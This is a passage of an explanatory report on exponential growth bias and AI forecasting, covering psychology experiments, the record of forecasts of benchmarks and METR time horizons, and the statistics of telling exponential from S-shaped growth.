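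*Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) tested whether people understand their own errors. The study separated arithmetic problems, where a person knows what to calculate but can't do it accurately, from conceptual problems, where a person misunderstands how the quantity grows. Participants could pay for help with the arithmetic on tasks of varying complexity. This help is of little use to someone who has chosen the wrong calculation, but what participants were willing to pay was almost unrelated to how much the help would improve their answers. Cordes and colleagues concluded that participants didn't understand how the two problems combine to produce their mistakes.

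Findings differ on whether mathematical ability reduces the bias. Florian Hutzler, first author of an experiment conducted during the pandemic, said in *COVID-19*, a University of Salzburg press article, that the bias is unrelated to mathematical aptitude or experience. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review protocol, cites studies that found the bias even in people with an advanced education in mathematics. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between the bias and education in general. But Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that people who knew more mathematics made smaller errors. These studies set different tasks and measured different kinds of knowledge, so they may not conflict. At most they show that expertise reduces the bias on some tasks, not that experts are free of it.

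### Do logarithmic charts help?

Ciccione and colleagues had 521 people extend trends in scatterplots, either by pointing to a place on the chart or by giving a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated exponential trends when the points were noisy. They did better when the chart showed a smooth curve instead of scattered points, and when it had a logarithmic axis. The logarithmic axis probably helped because it turns an exponential into a straight line, which people extend well.

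The same axis can mislead people who are only reading a chart, not extending it. On a logarithmic axis from 1 hour to 1,000 hours, the halfway mark is about 32 hours, but a reader used to ordinary axes may take it for 500. The last small step up the axis can cover more hours than all the earlier steps combined.

In an experiment by Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, as summarised in the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, people made more errors describing a graph when it had a logarithmic axis, but an ordinary linear axis misled them when they predicted how the growth would continue. A short mathematics lesson reduced both problems. A chart of AI progress often has to serve both purposes, so a logarithmic version is safer with a few values written beside the line.

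Levy and Tasoff tried a simple graphical explanation of compound growth, but it had no effect on participants' estimates. This was a stricter test than most because participants could use any tools they liked, and an aid adds less when people have a calculator. Of the remedies in these experiments, stating the doubling time has some of the clearest support, because Schonger and Sele assigned it at random and found a large improvement.

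### Expecting the growth to continue

All of this evidence concerns growth that is assumed to continue. The Swiss students heard how fast infections would grow over the 30 days, Levy and Tasoff's participants knew the interest rates, and Timmers and Wagenaar told people to suppose that nothing would stop the trend. A low answer is therefore an error, as long as the participant accepted the assumption.

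Participants who have seen epidemics fade and markets fill up may reasonably expect growth to level off, and may lower their estimates to allow for it. Schonger and Sele note that most or all exponential processes in the real world have limits, and that a logistic curve may describe them better in the long run.

This matters when the real future is unknown, because a naive linear forecast can be closer than a correctly calculated exponential one, even if the forecaster has no insight into the limits to growth. In the example at the start of the report, three years of growth take a 1-hour time horizon to 512 hours on the exponential path, 57 on the logistic path and 22 on the linear one. If the growth turned out to be logistic, the linear forecast would be 2.6 times too low, while the exponential forecast would be 9 times too high.

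A low forecast doesn't prove exponential growth bias, and a biased forecaster can still be accurate. One way to tell a miscalculation from an expected slowdown is to ask forecasters for the doubling time they expect in each period as well as the final value. If the final value is lower than their doubling times imply, they have miscalculated. If the numbers agree and the doubling times lengthen, they expect a slowdown, and only evidence about the trend can show whether they are right.

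## Have AI forecasters made the same mistake?

Several writers think they have. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that people expect linear change and that AI may be another exponential trend they fail to understand. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". Its example is a preprint that fitted an S-curve to METR's data just as new models exceeded the curve.

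Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the game-playing systems AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, made the argument in a 2025 essay, "Failing to understand the exponential, again". According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, talk of an AI bubble reminded him of early 2020, when politicians and journalists kept treating a global pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend made it obvious. He disputed claims that AI had stalled, citing two groups of evaluations, one of them METR's, that he thought showed continuing exponential improvement.

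The essay claims that the AI trend is continuing and that people who doubt this can't read an exponential. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. Commentators who call AI a bubble rarely give a number and a date, so nobody can measure their error. Forecasters do give both, and many of those dates have now passed.

### Benchmark scores

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict AI scores on two benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasts were too low, as were those in a follow-up contest for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting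 contests, had not. The two reviews disagree about whether the experts or the superforecasters did worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern in a tournament it held between June and October 2022. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 participants and 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. AI models scored much higher than the participants expected on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters in particular underestimated AI. Across all 38 questions, though, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

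These forecasts were too low, but they are weak evidence of exponential growth bias. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long. Someone who predicts 15% for a model that scores 50% has misjudged when the steep middle of an S-curve would arrive, which is a different mistake from miscalculating compound growth.

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

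A reader's comment on that post makes the miss look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems. At the time of the survey, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. With so few problems, a model with a 14% chance on each would get five or more right about once in twenty tries. The question also counts the best of many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but the set is too small to tell by how much.

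### Time horizons

METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, so forecasts of it are a better place to look for linear thinking. Someone who expects last year's gain to repeat will predict at most a doubling over the next year, because last year's gain can't be larger than today's total. A higher forecast must come from something else, such as compounding or a line through only the latest and steepest data.

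On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published predictions for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence. The longest 50% horizon at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. If she had assumed that the horizon would keep growing by the same number of hours each year, her forecast would have been 10 hours at most.

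She described her method a few weeks later in Planned Obsolescence (2026). From 2019 to 2025 the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year. Extrapolating that rate gave somewhat under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case growth had sped up. Then METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours. Cotra now thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

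The forecast hasn't resolved, and it may never resolve clearly, because METR's estimates are imprecise for time horizons this long. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable. Cotra put more weight on the model's results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person over 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

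Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute's panel forecast the shorter 80% horizon. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The table shows the doubling time that each forecast for the end of 2026 implies, counting from the date of the forecast.

| Forecast | Starting horizon | End of 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January (50% horizon) | 4.8 hours | 24 hours | 5 months |
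| Cotra, after Opus 4.6 (50%) | 12 hours | over 100 hours | under 3.5 months |
| Panel, experts (80%) | 1.5 hours | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months |
| Panel, superforecasters (80%) | 1.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months |
| Panel, public (80%) | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 8.4 months |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already within the range of the expert and superforecaster medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

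The experts and superforecasters probably forecast too low, but their medians are close to what correct compounding gives with a doubling time of seven months, which O'Neill and colleagues use for the long-run trend. If the panellists calculated this way, they compounded correctly from an outdated growth rate. People who follow the trend closely were similarly surprised. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an update after Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat expectations and Opus 4.6 then beat them again.

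Cotra also made ten predictions about particular tasks, giving five about an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and five about a 20% chance. She scored them as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. Several AI systems had got full marks at July's International Mathematical Olympiad, including on the hardest problem, which she had given an 80% chance. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished the video game Pokémon Red in May. Nobody had shown an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from organising a wedding. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. But she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, and she notes that such tasks are also easier for AI.

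### Errors in both directions

Linear thinking should make forecasts of an exponentially growing quantity too low. In AI Digest's survey about 2025, some forecasts were too low and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers of 421 respondents with what happened.

| Quantity | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
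|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
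| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most respondents had only a few years' experience in AI, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they don't represent experts in general. Cotra, who came third, overestimated results on nearly every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue.

The missed forecast on SWE-bench Verified may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the pace of AI progress. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, about 28% of the benchmark. At least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's "OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on". That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, enough to make a score of 88% very hard to reach honestly. Epoch AI had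 earlier doubted that faulty problems were holding scores down.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, was mostly too fast. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That estimate was revised to about 75% in July. A year of the scenario takes about 18 months at 65% and 16 months at 75%.

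The predictions behind that single figure varied widely in accuracy. AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October instead of June. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. In a later reply on Second Thoughts, one of the paper's authors said that revenue had moved further ahead since the grading.

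METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from AI Futures Project's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The group had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, a mistake in the starting value rather than the growth rate. It explains that METR had not yet released its study of programmers, which found that AI tools slowed them down.

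The average also depends on the weighting. The 65% figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which the authors thought was too many.

They have since pushed their own dates back, during 2025, and then brought them forward in 2026. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that a leading company would value above all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

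Metaculus, a forecasting website, has a long-running question on when the first "general AI system" will appear. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median answer was 2062 in 2020 and 2032 in April 2026, though it didn't move steadily. Metaculus's own list of questions on AGI (artificial general intelligence) showed October 2032 on 26 July 2026. None of these forecasts can be checked yet, so the 30-year shift doesn't show that forecasters are now right. But if they simply couldn't grasp the speed of AI, we would expect them to keep moving their dates earlier, and between 2025 and 2026 the median moved later.

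### Where the errors came from

Among the forecasts in the 2025 survey that were too low, the revenue forecast missed by the largest factor, and linear thinking can't explain that error. A linear forecast would have added the previous year's gain, which could at most have doubled the starting figure to $9.4 billion, but the median forecast was $16 billion. Many respondents wrote that they were extrapolating growth of two to three times a year.

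Two other errors account for the shortfall. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. Revenue then grew 4.75-fold, about 1.4 times the 3.4-fold growth implied by the median forecast. Multiplying the two errors gives the full 1.9-fold miss. The same test is useful for any forecast that is too low. If redoing the calculation with the true starting value and growth rate gives the right answer, the forecaster's arithmetic was sound.

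Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* made a much more serious mistake of this kind. It used an exponential model to estimate when developers would have enough computing power for AGI, and its answer centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* compares the report's assumptions with later data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate gives 600-fold growth and the second gives 140,000-fold. Her formula did the compounding, so exponential growth bias could not have affected that step.

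Most of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year, a rise of about 200%. Her main source had found that efficiency on an image-recognition task doubled every 16 months, which is about 68% a year. She deliberately assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on the broad abilities AGI would need. On a logarithmic scale, this caution explains about a third of her error. The rest came from the source, which measured an easy task on which researchers had already found the simplest improvements.

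Experts had reasons to be cautious about AI. Open Philanthropy (2016) found that after about 1973 few of them discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, partly because the field's earlier optimism had failed. More recently, the post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* objected to justifying short timelines with straight lines on graphs. Its author knew what the trend implied but distrusted it, and added in 2026, "It looks like I was wrong!" A survey could distinguish this kind of caution from exponential growth bias by asking forecasters what value the past trend implies and what value they actually expect. A cautious forecaster would get the trend value right but expect a lower one, while someone with exponential growth bias would get the trend value wrong.

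Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores well and still misjudge practical use. The 2025 respondents were close on several benchmarks but underestimated revenue by nearly half. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench tasks are much tidier than real research, with quick feedback and little parallel work. METR (2026) gives a similar warning about its time horizon, since every task in one of its main sets is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months need collaboration. Even the scores may not be comparable over time, because *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that new benchmark versions did not always keep the same scale and that testing procedures changed. If people forecast both scores and practical use for the same date and are wrong only about use, they misjudged how the two are linked.

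The institute's panel may have made a trace of the laboratory error in its longer forecasts. Panellists also forecast when AI would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Both experts and superforecasters should have expected this around September 2027, given the doubling times implied by their forecasts for 2026, but the superforecasters' median was 2028. Linear growth from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.5 hours at the end of the year would, if continued, reach 8 hours in July 2028.

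Neglect of compounding would produce this pattern, but so would expecting growth to slow. The experts' median was 2030, later than even a straight line through their own numbers, so many of them probably expected a slowdown. Medians can also mislead here, because the person in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Comparing each panellist's two answers would avoid that problem.

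## Can early data tell an exponential from an S-curve?

Looking for a slowdown in early data is a poor way to test a forecast that AI progress will level off. An S-curve stays close to an exponential until it nears the middle of its rise, and measurements of AI capability are too imprecise to show the small gap between the two before then.

### How far an S-curve falls behind

The size of the gap follows from the logistic formula, x(t) = K / (1 + A × e^(−rt)), where K is the ceiling and A is short for (K − x₀)/x₀. Early on, A × e^(−rt) is much larger than 1, so the 1 barely matters and the curve is close to the exponential (K/A) × e^(rt). Dividing the logistic curve by this exponential gives

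A × e^(−rt) / (1 + A × e^(−rt)) = 1 − x(t)/K.

The percentage by which an S-curve falls below its early exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential, and at the inflection point it is 50% below. The table shows the gap for a quantity that initially doubles every 4 months.

| Months from inflection point | Share of ceiling reached | Exponential ÷ S-curve |
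|---|---|---|
| −12 | 11% | 1.1 |
| −8 | 20% | 1.25 |
| −4 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 4 | 67% | 3 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 |
| 12 | 89% | 9 |

The error bars on time horizons have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, according to a January 2026 note by METR, and they are wider for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A model released at an S-curve's inflection point could have half the horizon the exponential predicts, and its error bars would still include the prediction.

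The bend is hard to detect even with data from many models, because analysts don't know the early exponential in advance. They have to fit one to the same data, which hides much of the bend. If the data are evenly spread over the last 32 months before the inflection point, the best-fitting exponential doubles every 4.4 months, compared with every 4 months for the early exponential, and the S-curve ends only about 24% below the fit. The two curves are within 12% of each other for most of that period. If each model's time horizon had independent error bars of a factor of two, a standard significance test would need about 125 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the bend. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate error bars suggest, which would lower that number, but its frontier trend uses far fewer models.

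A year after the inflection point the exponential is nine times too high, and the slowdown is hard to miss.

### Why better measurements would not settle it

More precise data would help only if we knew the exact shape of the slowdown. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write S-shaped growth as

dy/dt = k × H(y) × y.

Here k is the early growth rate and H is a damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. For a logistic curve, H is 1 − y/K. Early data give a good estimate of k, because H is still close to 1, but they contain very little information about how H will fall later.

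If we knew the curve was logistic, three exact measurements would be enough to calculate its ceiling. But real damping can start later. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a curve that is purely exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Two such curves, with ceilings of 100 hours and 10,000 hours, can be identical up to 50 hours, so no one could tell them apart, even with infinitely many perfect measurements below 50 hours.

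An analyst can still fit a logistic curve to early data to estimate the inflection point and the ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues found that both estimates tend to be wrong in a predictable way. The estimated inflection point falls close to the present, and the estimated ceiling tends towards twice the current level. They cite a peer-reviewed study from July 2020 that used a logistic model to forecast a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. They advise treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping sets in early.

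Knowing the growth rate from another source should make the ceiling easier to estimate. Sandberg and colleagues tested this 500 times, each time using five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the analysis assumed beforehand that every ceiling from 0 to 2 was equally likely. Under that assumption, an analyst who learned nothing from the data would have estimated the ceiling correctly, at 1.

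*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) gives a rule of thumb based on about 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. Measurements of AI time horizons have errors far larger than 10%, and nobody can check whether they cover half of the curve's range without already knowing the ceiling.

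*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) adds that logistic fits tend to put the ceiling too low, and that noisy data make this bias worse. Modis compensates by fitting each series several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later.

In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier generated noisy points from a known S-curve and refitted the curve as each new point arrived. The fit was still wrong after more than 40 points, well into the steep middle stretch, and matched the true curve only when the data began to level off. Epidemiologists face the same delay. In the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, the method in *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* could detect turning points only 5 to 10 days after they had happened. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in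 a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

### An S-curve fitted to METR's horizons

In February 2026, three University of Pennsylvania researchers challenged METR's exponential trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). Kwa and colleagues had reported that an S-curve fitted to their data had its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

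They were right that METR's close fit doesn't rule out an S-curve. The exponential accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons (R² = 0.98). But a fitted exponential would account for 99.6% in the 32-month example above, where the true curve is logistic and there is no measurement error.

The estimated inflection date of June 2025 implies a low ceiling. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR had estimated time horizons of 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. A curve with its inflection point between those values levels off at roughly four hours.

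The fit depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve misses the horizons of two models by 20% each. For GPT-4, whose horizon Nguyen and Fithian give as 4 minutes, the miss is 0.8 minutes, or 0.64 when squared. For a model at 160 minutes, about where the best of the 15 stood, the miss is 32 minutes, or 1,024 when squared. The same proportional error counts 1,600 times as much at 160 minutes as at 4 minutes, and about 23 million times as much as at GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds.

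In effect, this method fits only the newest models. Ge and colleagues point out that these models, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, lie close to a straight line on a linear axis. A logistic curve is straightest around its inflection point, so fitting one to a nearly straight series tends to put the inflection point somewhere in the middle. The middle of the period these models cover is mid-April 2025, and the fitted inflection point is seven weeks later.

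METR's measurements are closer to being off by the same factor at every horizon than by the same number of minutes, which favours calculating squared error on the logarithm of the horizon. Epoch AI also takes the logarithm of the horizon before comparing curves.

### Comparing the errors

Ge and colleagues also built a more detailed model, which separates two sources of progress. Base capability comes mainly from training larger models on more and better data. Reasoning comes from further training that teaches a model to work through a problem step by step before answering, which began with o1. They multiplied the two:

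horizon = γ₁ × b(date) × (1 + γ₂ × r(date)).

Here b is base capability, r is reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. For models without reasoning, r is zero. Ge and colleagues tried S-curves, exponentials and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomials) for b and r. With S-curves, the inflection point was 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

The table gives the errors they reported. The last column is the square root of the mean squared error, which expresses the error in minutes.

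| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in minutes | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, S-curves | Probability of the task results | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, splines | Probability of the task results | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

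The single S-curve scores much better than the others, but it is the only one fitted to minimise the quantity in the table. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

The bottom row shows that the ranking is weak evidence about shape. If γ₂ is close to zero, the model with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's, so it could have matched METR's error almost exactly. Instead, its error is more than eight times as large. Both models grow exponentially, so the difference must come from how Ge and colleagues fitted them.

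They list other limitations. They tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and their two-part models have more adjustable parameters than METR's. They haven't validated the assumption that base capability and reasoning multiply, and other kinds of progress may matter. They call continued exponential improvement plausible and say that data alone can't rule out either view. Their stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. *Position*, the position paper version of the work, appeared at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. It has the firmer title "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially" and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

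### Can a series of S-curves look exponential?

The two-part model rests on the same idea as Kurzweil's reply to Modis, that a new technology takes over as the last one levels off. Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about it. They multiply k identical S-curves whose inflection points come at regular intervals α:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

They conclude that growth is exponential before the first inflection point, continues at a declining rate until the last one, and then stops.

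The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and the growth rate of σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), which is close to 1 well before a factor's inflection point and close to 0 well after it. The product's growth rate is therefore roughly the number of factors that haven't reached their inflection points. With five factors, it falls in steps from 5 to 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the doubling time starts at 4 months, it lengthens to 5 months, then 6.7, 10 and 20, before growth stops.

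This product grows nearly exponentially at first, but on a logarithmic axis it bends downwards from the first inflection point to the last. METR's time horizons have not followed that pattern, since their doubling time has been shorter since 2024 than it was before.

A small change to the formula gives a better match. In the theorem, every factor starts near zero and is already growing at the full rate before any inflection point. In the model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, the reasoning factor is 1 + γ₂ × r, which has no effect until reasoning arrives and then raises the horizon by a limited multiple. Suppose a new technique of this kind appears every year, and each one eventually makes the horizon eight times as long. Although the effect of each technique levels off, the horizon grows eightfold a year on average, or doubles every 4 months, for as long as new ones arrive. On a logarithmic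 axis, its path is a straight line with ripples.

If new techniques stopped arriving, growth would fade as the gains from the last one ran out. The earlier data would have given no warning, because it would look the same whether or not another technique was on its way. Ge and colleagues accept this, writing that the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that judging this requires knowledge of the field.

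### What happened to the fitted ceiling

In January, before the preprint appeared, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models. That was above the four-hour ceiling, but the error bars were too wide for this estimate alone to refute the curve. Much higher estimates followed. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR put Anthropic's Mythos preview at 16 hours or more.

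Some of the difference comes from a change in the test. METR had enlarged its set of tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion puts it at a little over six hours. The lower end of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is below that, so this model alone leaves some doubt about whether the ceiling has been passed. Mythos leaves much less doubt, even though METR's estimates are unreliable for horizons that long.

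Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, gives the Wharton paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" for what happened to its curve when the next model came out. Alexander agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but points out that it need not do so when someone analyses it. The Wharton fit has both biases that Sandberg and colleagues describe. Its inflection point was less than six months before the newest model in the data, and its ceiling was about one and a half times that model's horizon.

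The more detailed model with two S-curves did no better. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier data could hardly have distinguished the two, but the new models' time horizons were above both. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025 to about 6½ hours by February 2026, roughly half of Opus 4.6's estimate. The misses therefore suggest that both forecasts grew too slowly, but they don't favour an exponential over an S-curve.

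They also can't show whether there is a higher ceiling. By the formula at the start of this section, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is only 1.6% below its early exponential when it reaches 16 hours, a gap too small for any current measurement to detect.

### Four shapes for the same data

Moss (2026) reanalyzed METR's newer data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and reached a similar conclusion without committing to one curve. Moss replaced METR's two separate steps with a single Bayesian model. Such a model starts from stated assumptions about what is likely and updates them with the data, giving a range of probable values for every quantity.

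METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend, but Moss estimated both together. In Moss's model, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random amount because some one-hour tasks are much harder than others. An AI model's ability depends on its release date. Ability behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so if ability rises in a straight line over time, the horizon grows exponentially.

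Moss tried four shapes for the growth of ability: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off at a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, even when Moss scored them on how well they would predict results left out of the fit, but their forecasts were very different. The table shows when each shape reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, a length that some forecasters associate with fully automated coding. The 95% ranges are in brackets.

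| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic (superexponential horizon) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
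| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Three of the shapes reach one month within ten months of each other, then spread out. Getting from one month to 125 years requires about 10.6 doublings, which take 46 months on the straight line, at a little over 4 months each, but only 25 months on the quadratic.

The power law can represent growth that is slower or faster than exponential, and Moss's fit favoured faster. The saturating curve fits just as well, though, so this result is evidence against a slowdown only if we have already ruled out a ceiling. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The saturating curve's ceiling is as doubtful as the Wharton one, because Moss's data also stop before any clear levelling off.

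One of the METR staff who replied in the comments pointed out that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period. Moss then added the older models. The four shapes still scored about equally, although all of them fit poorly around a visible kink in the trend in about 2024. Moss preferred to leave the older models out, arguing that they are little help in predicting the future.

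The other disagreement was over 80% horizons. Moss argued that METR overstated them about tenfold, because METR's method describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, while the hardest tasks of that length lower the average success rate. METR's staff answered that their curves already reflect this spread because they are fitted to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard. Moss withdrew the claim about what METR's method measures but didn't accept that it captures the spread properly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, but its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. The choice between Moss's two definitions moves the forecast for a one-month 80% horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the shape of the trend, but doesn't help decide which shape is right.

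The statistician thought the difference might come from the tasks whose human times METR had to estimate. Those estimates are rough. The statistician had heard that, for tasks with both an estimate and real attempts, only about 60% of METR's estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss treated all the times as exact and warned that this makes the ranges in the table too narrow. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had done them, so the measurements are weakest where a slowdown would show first.

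## Does the choice of measure decide the shape?

The choice of measure partly decides the shape. A percentage score has to level off, because no AI model can get more than 100%, while a time horizon can in principle keep doubling forever. The same progress can therefore look like an S-curve on one chart and an exponential on another.

### Scores that stop at 100%

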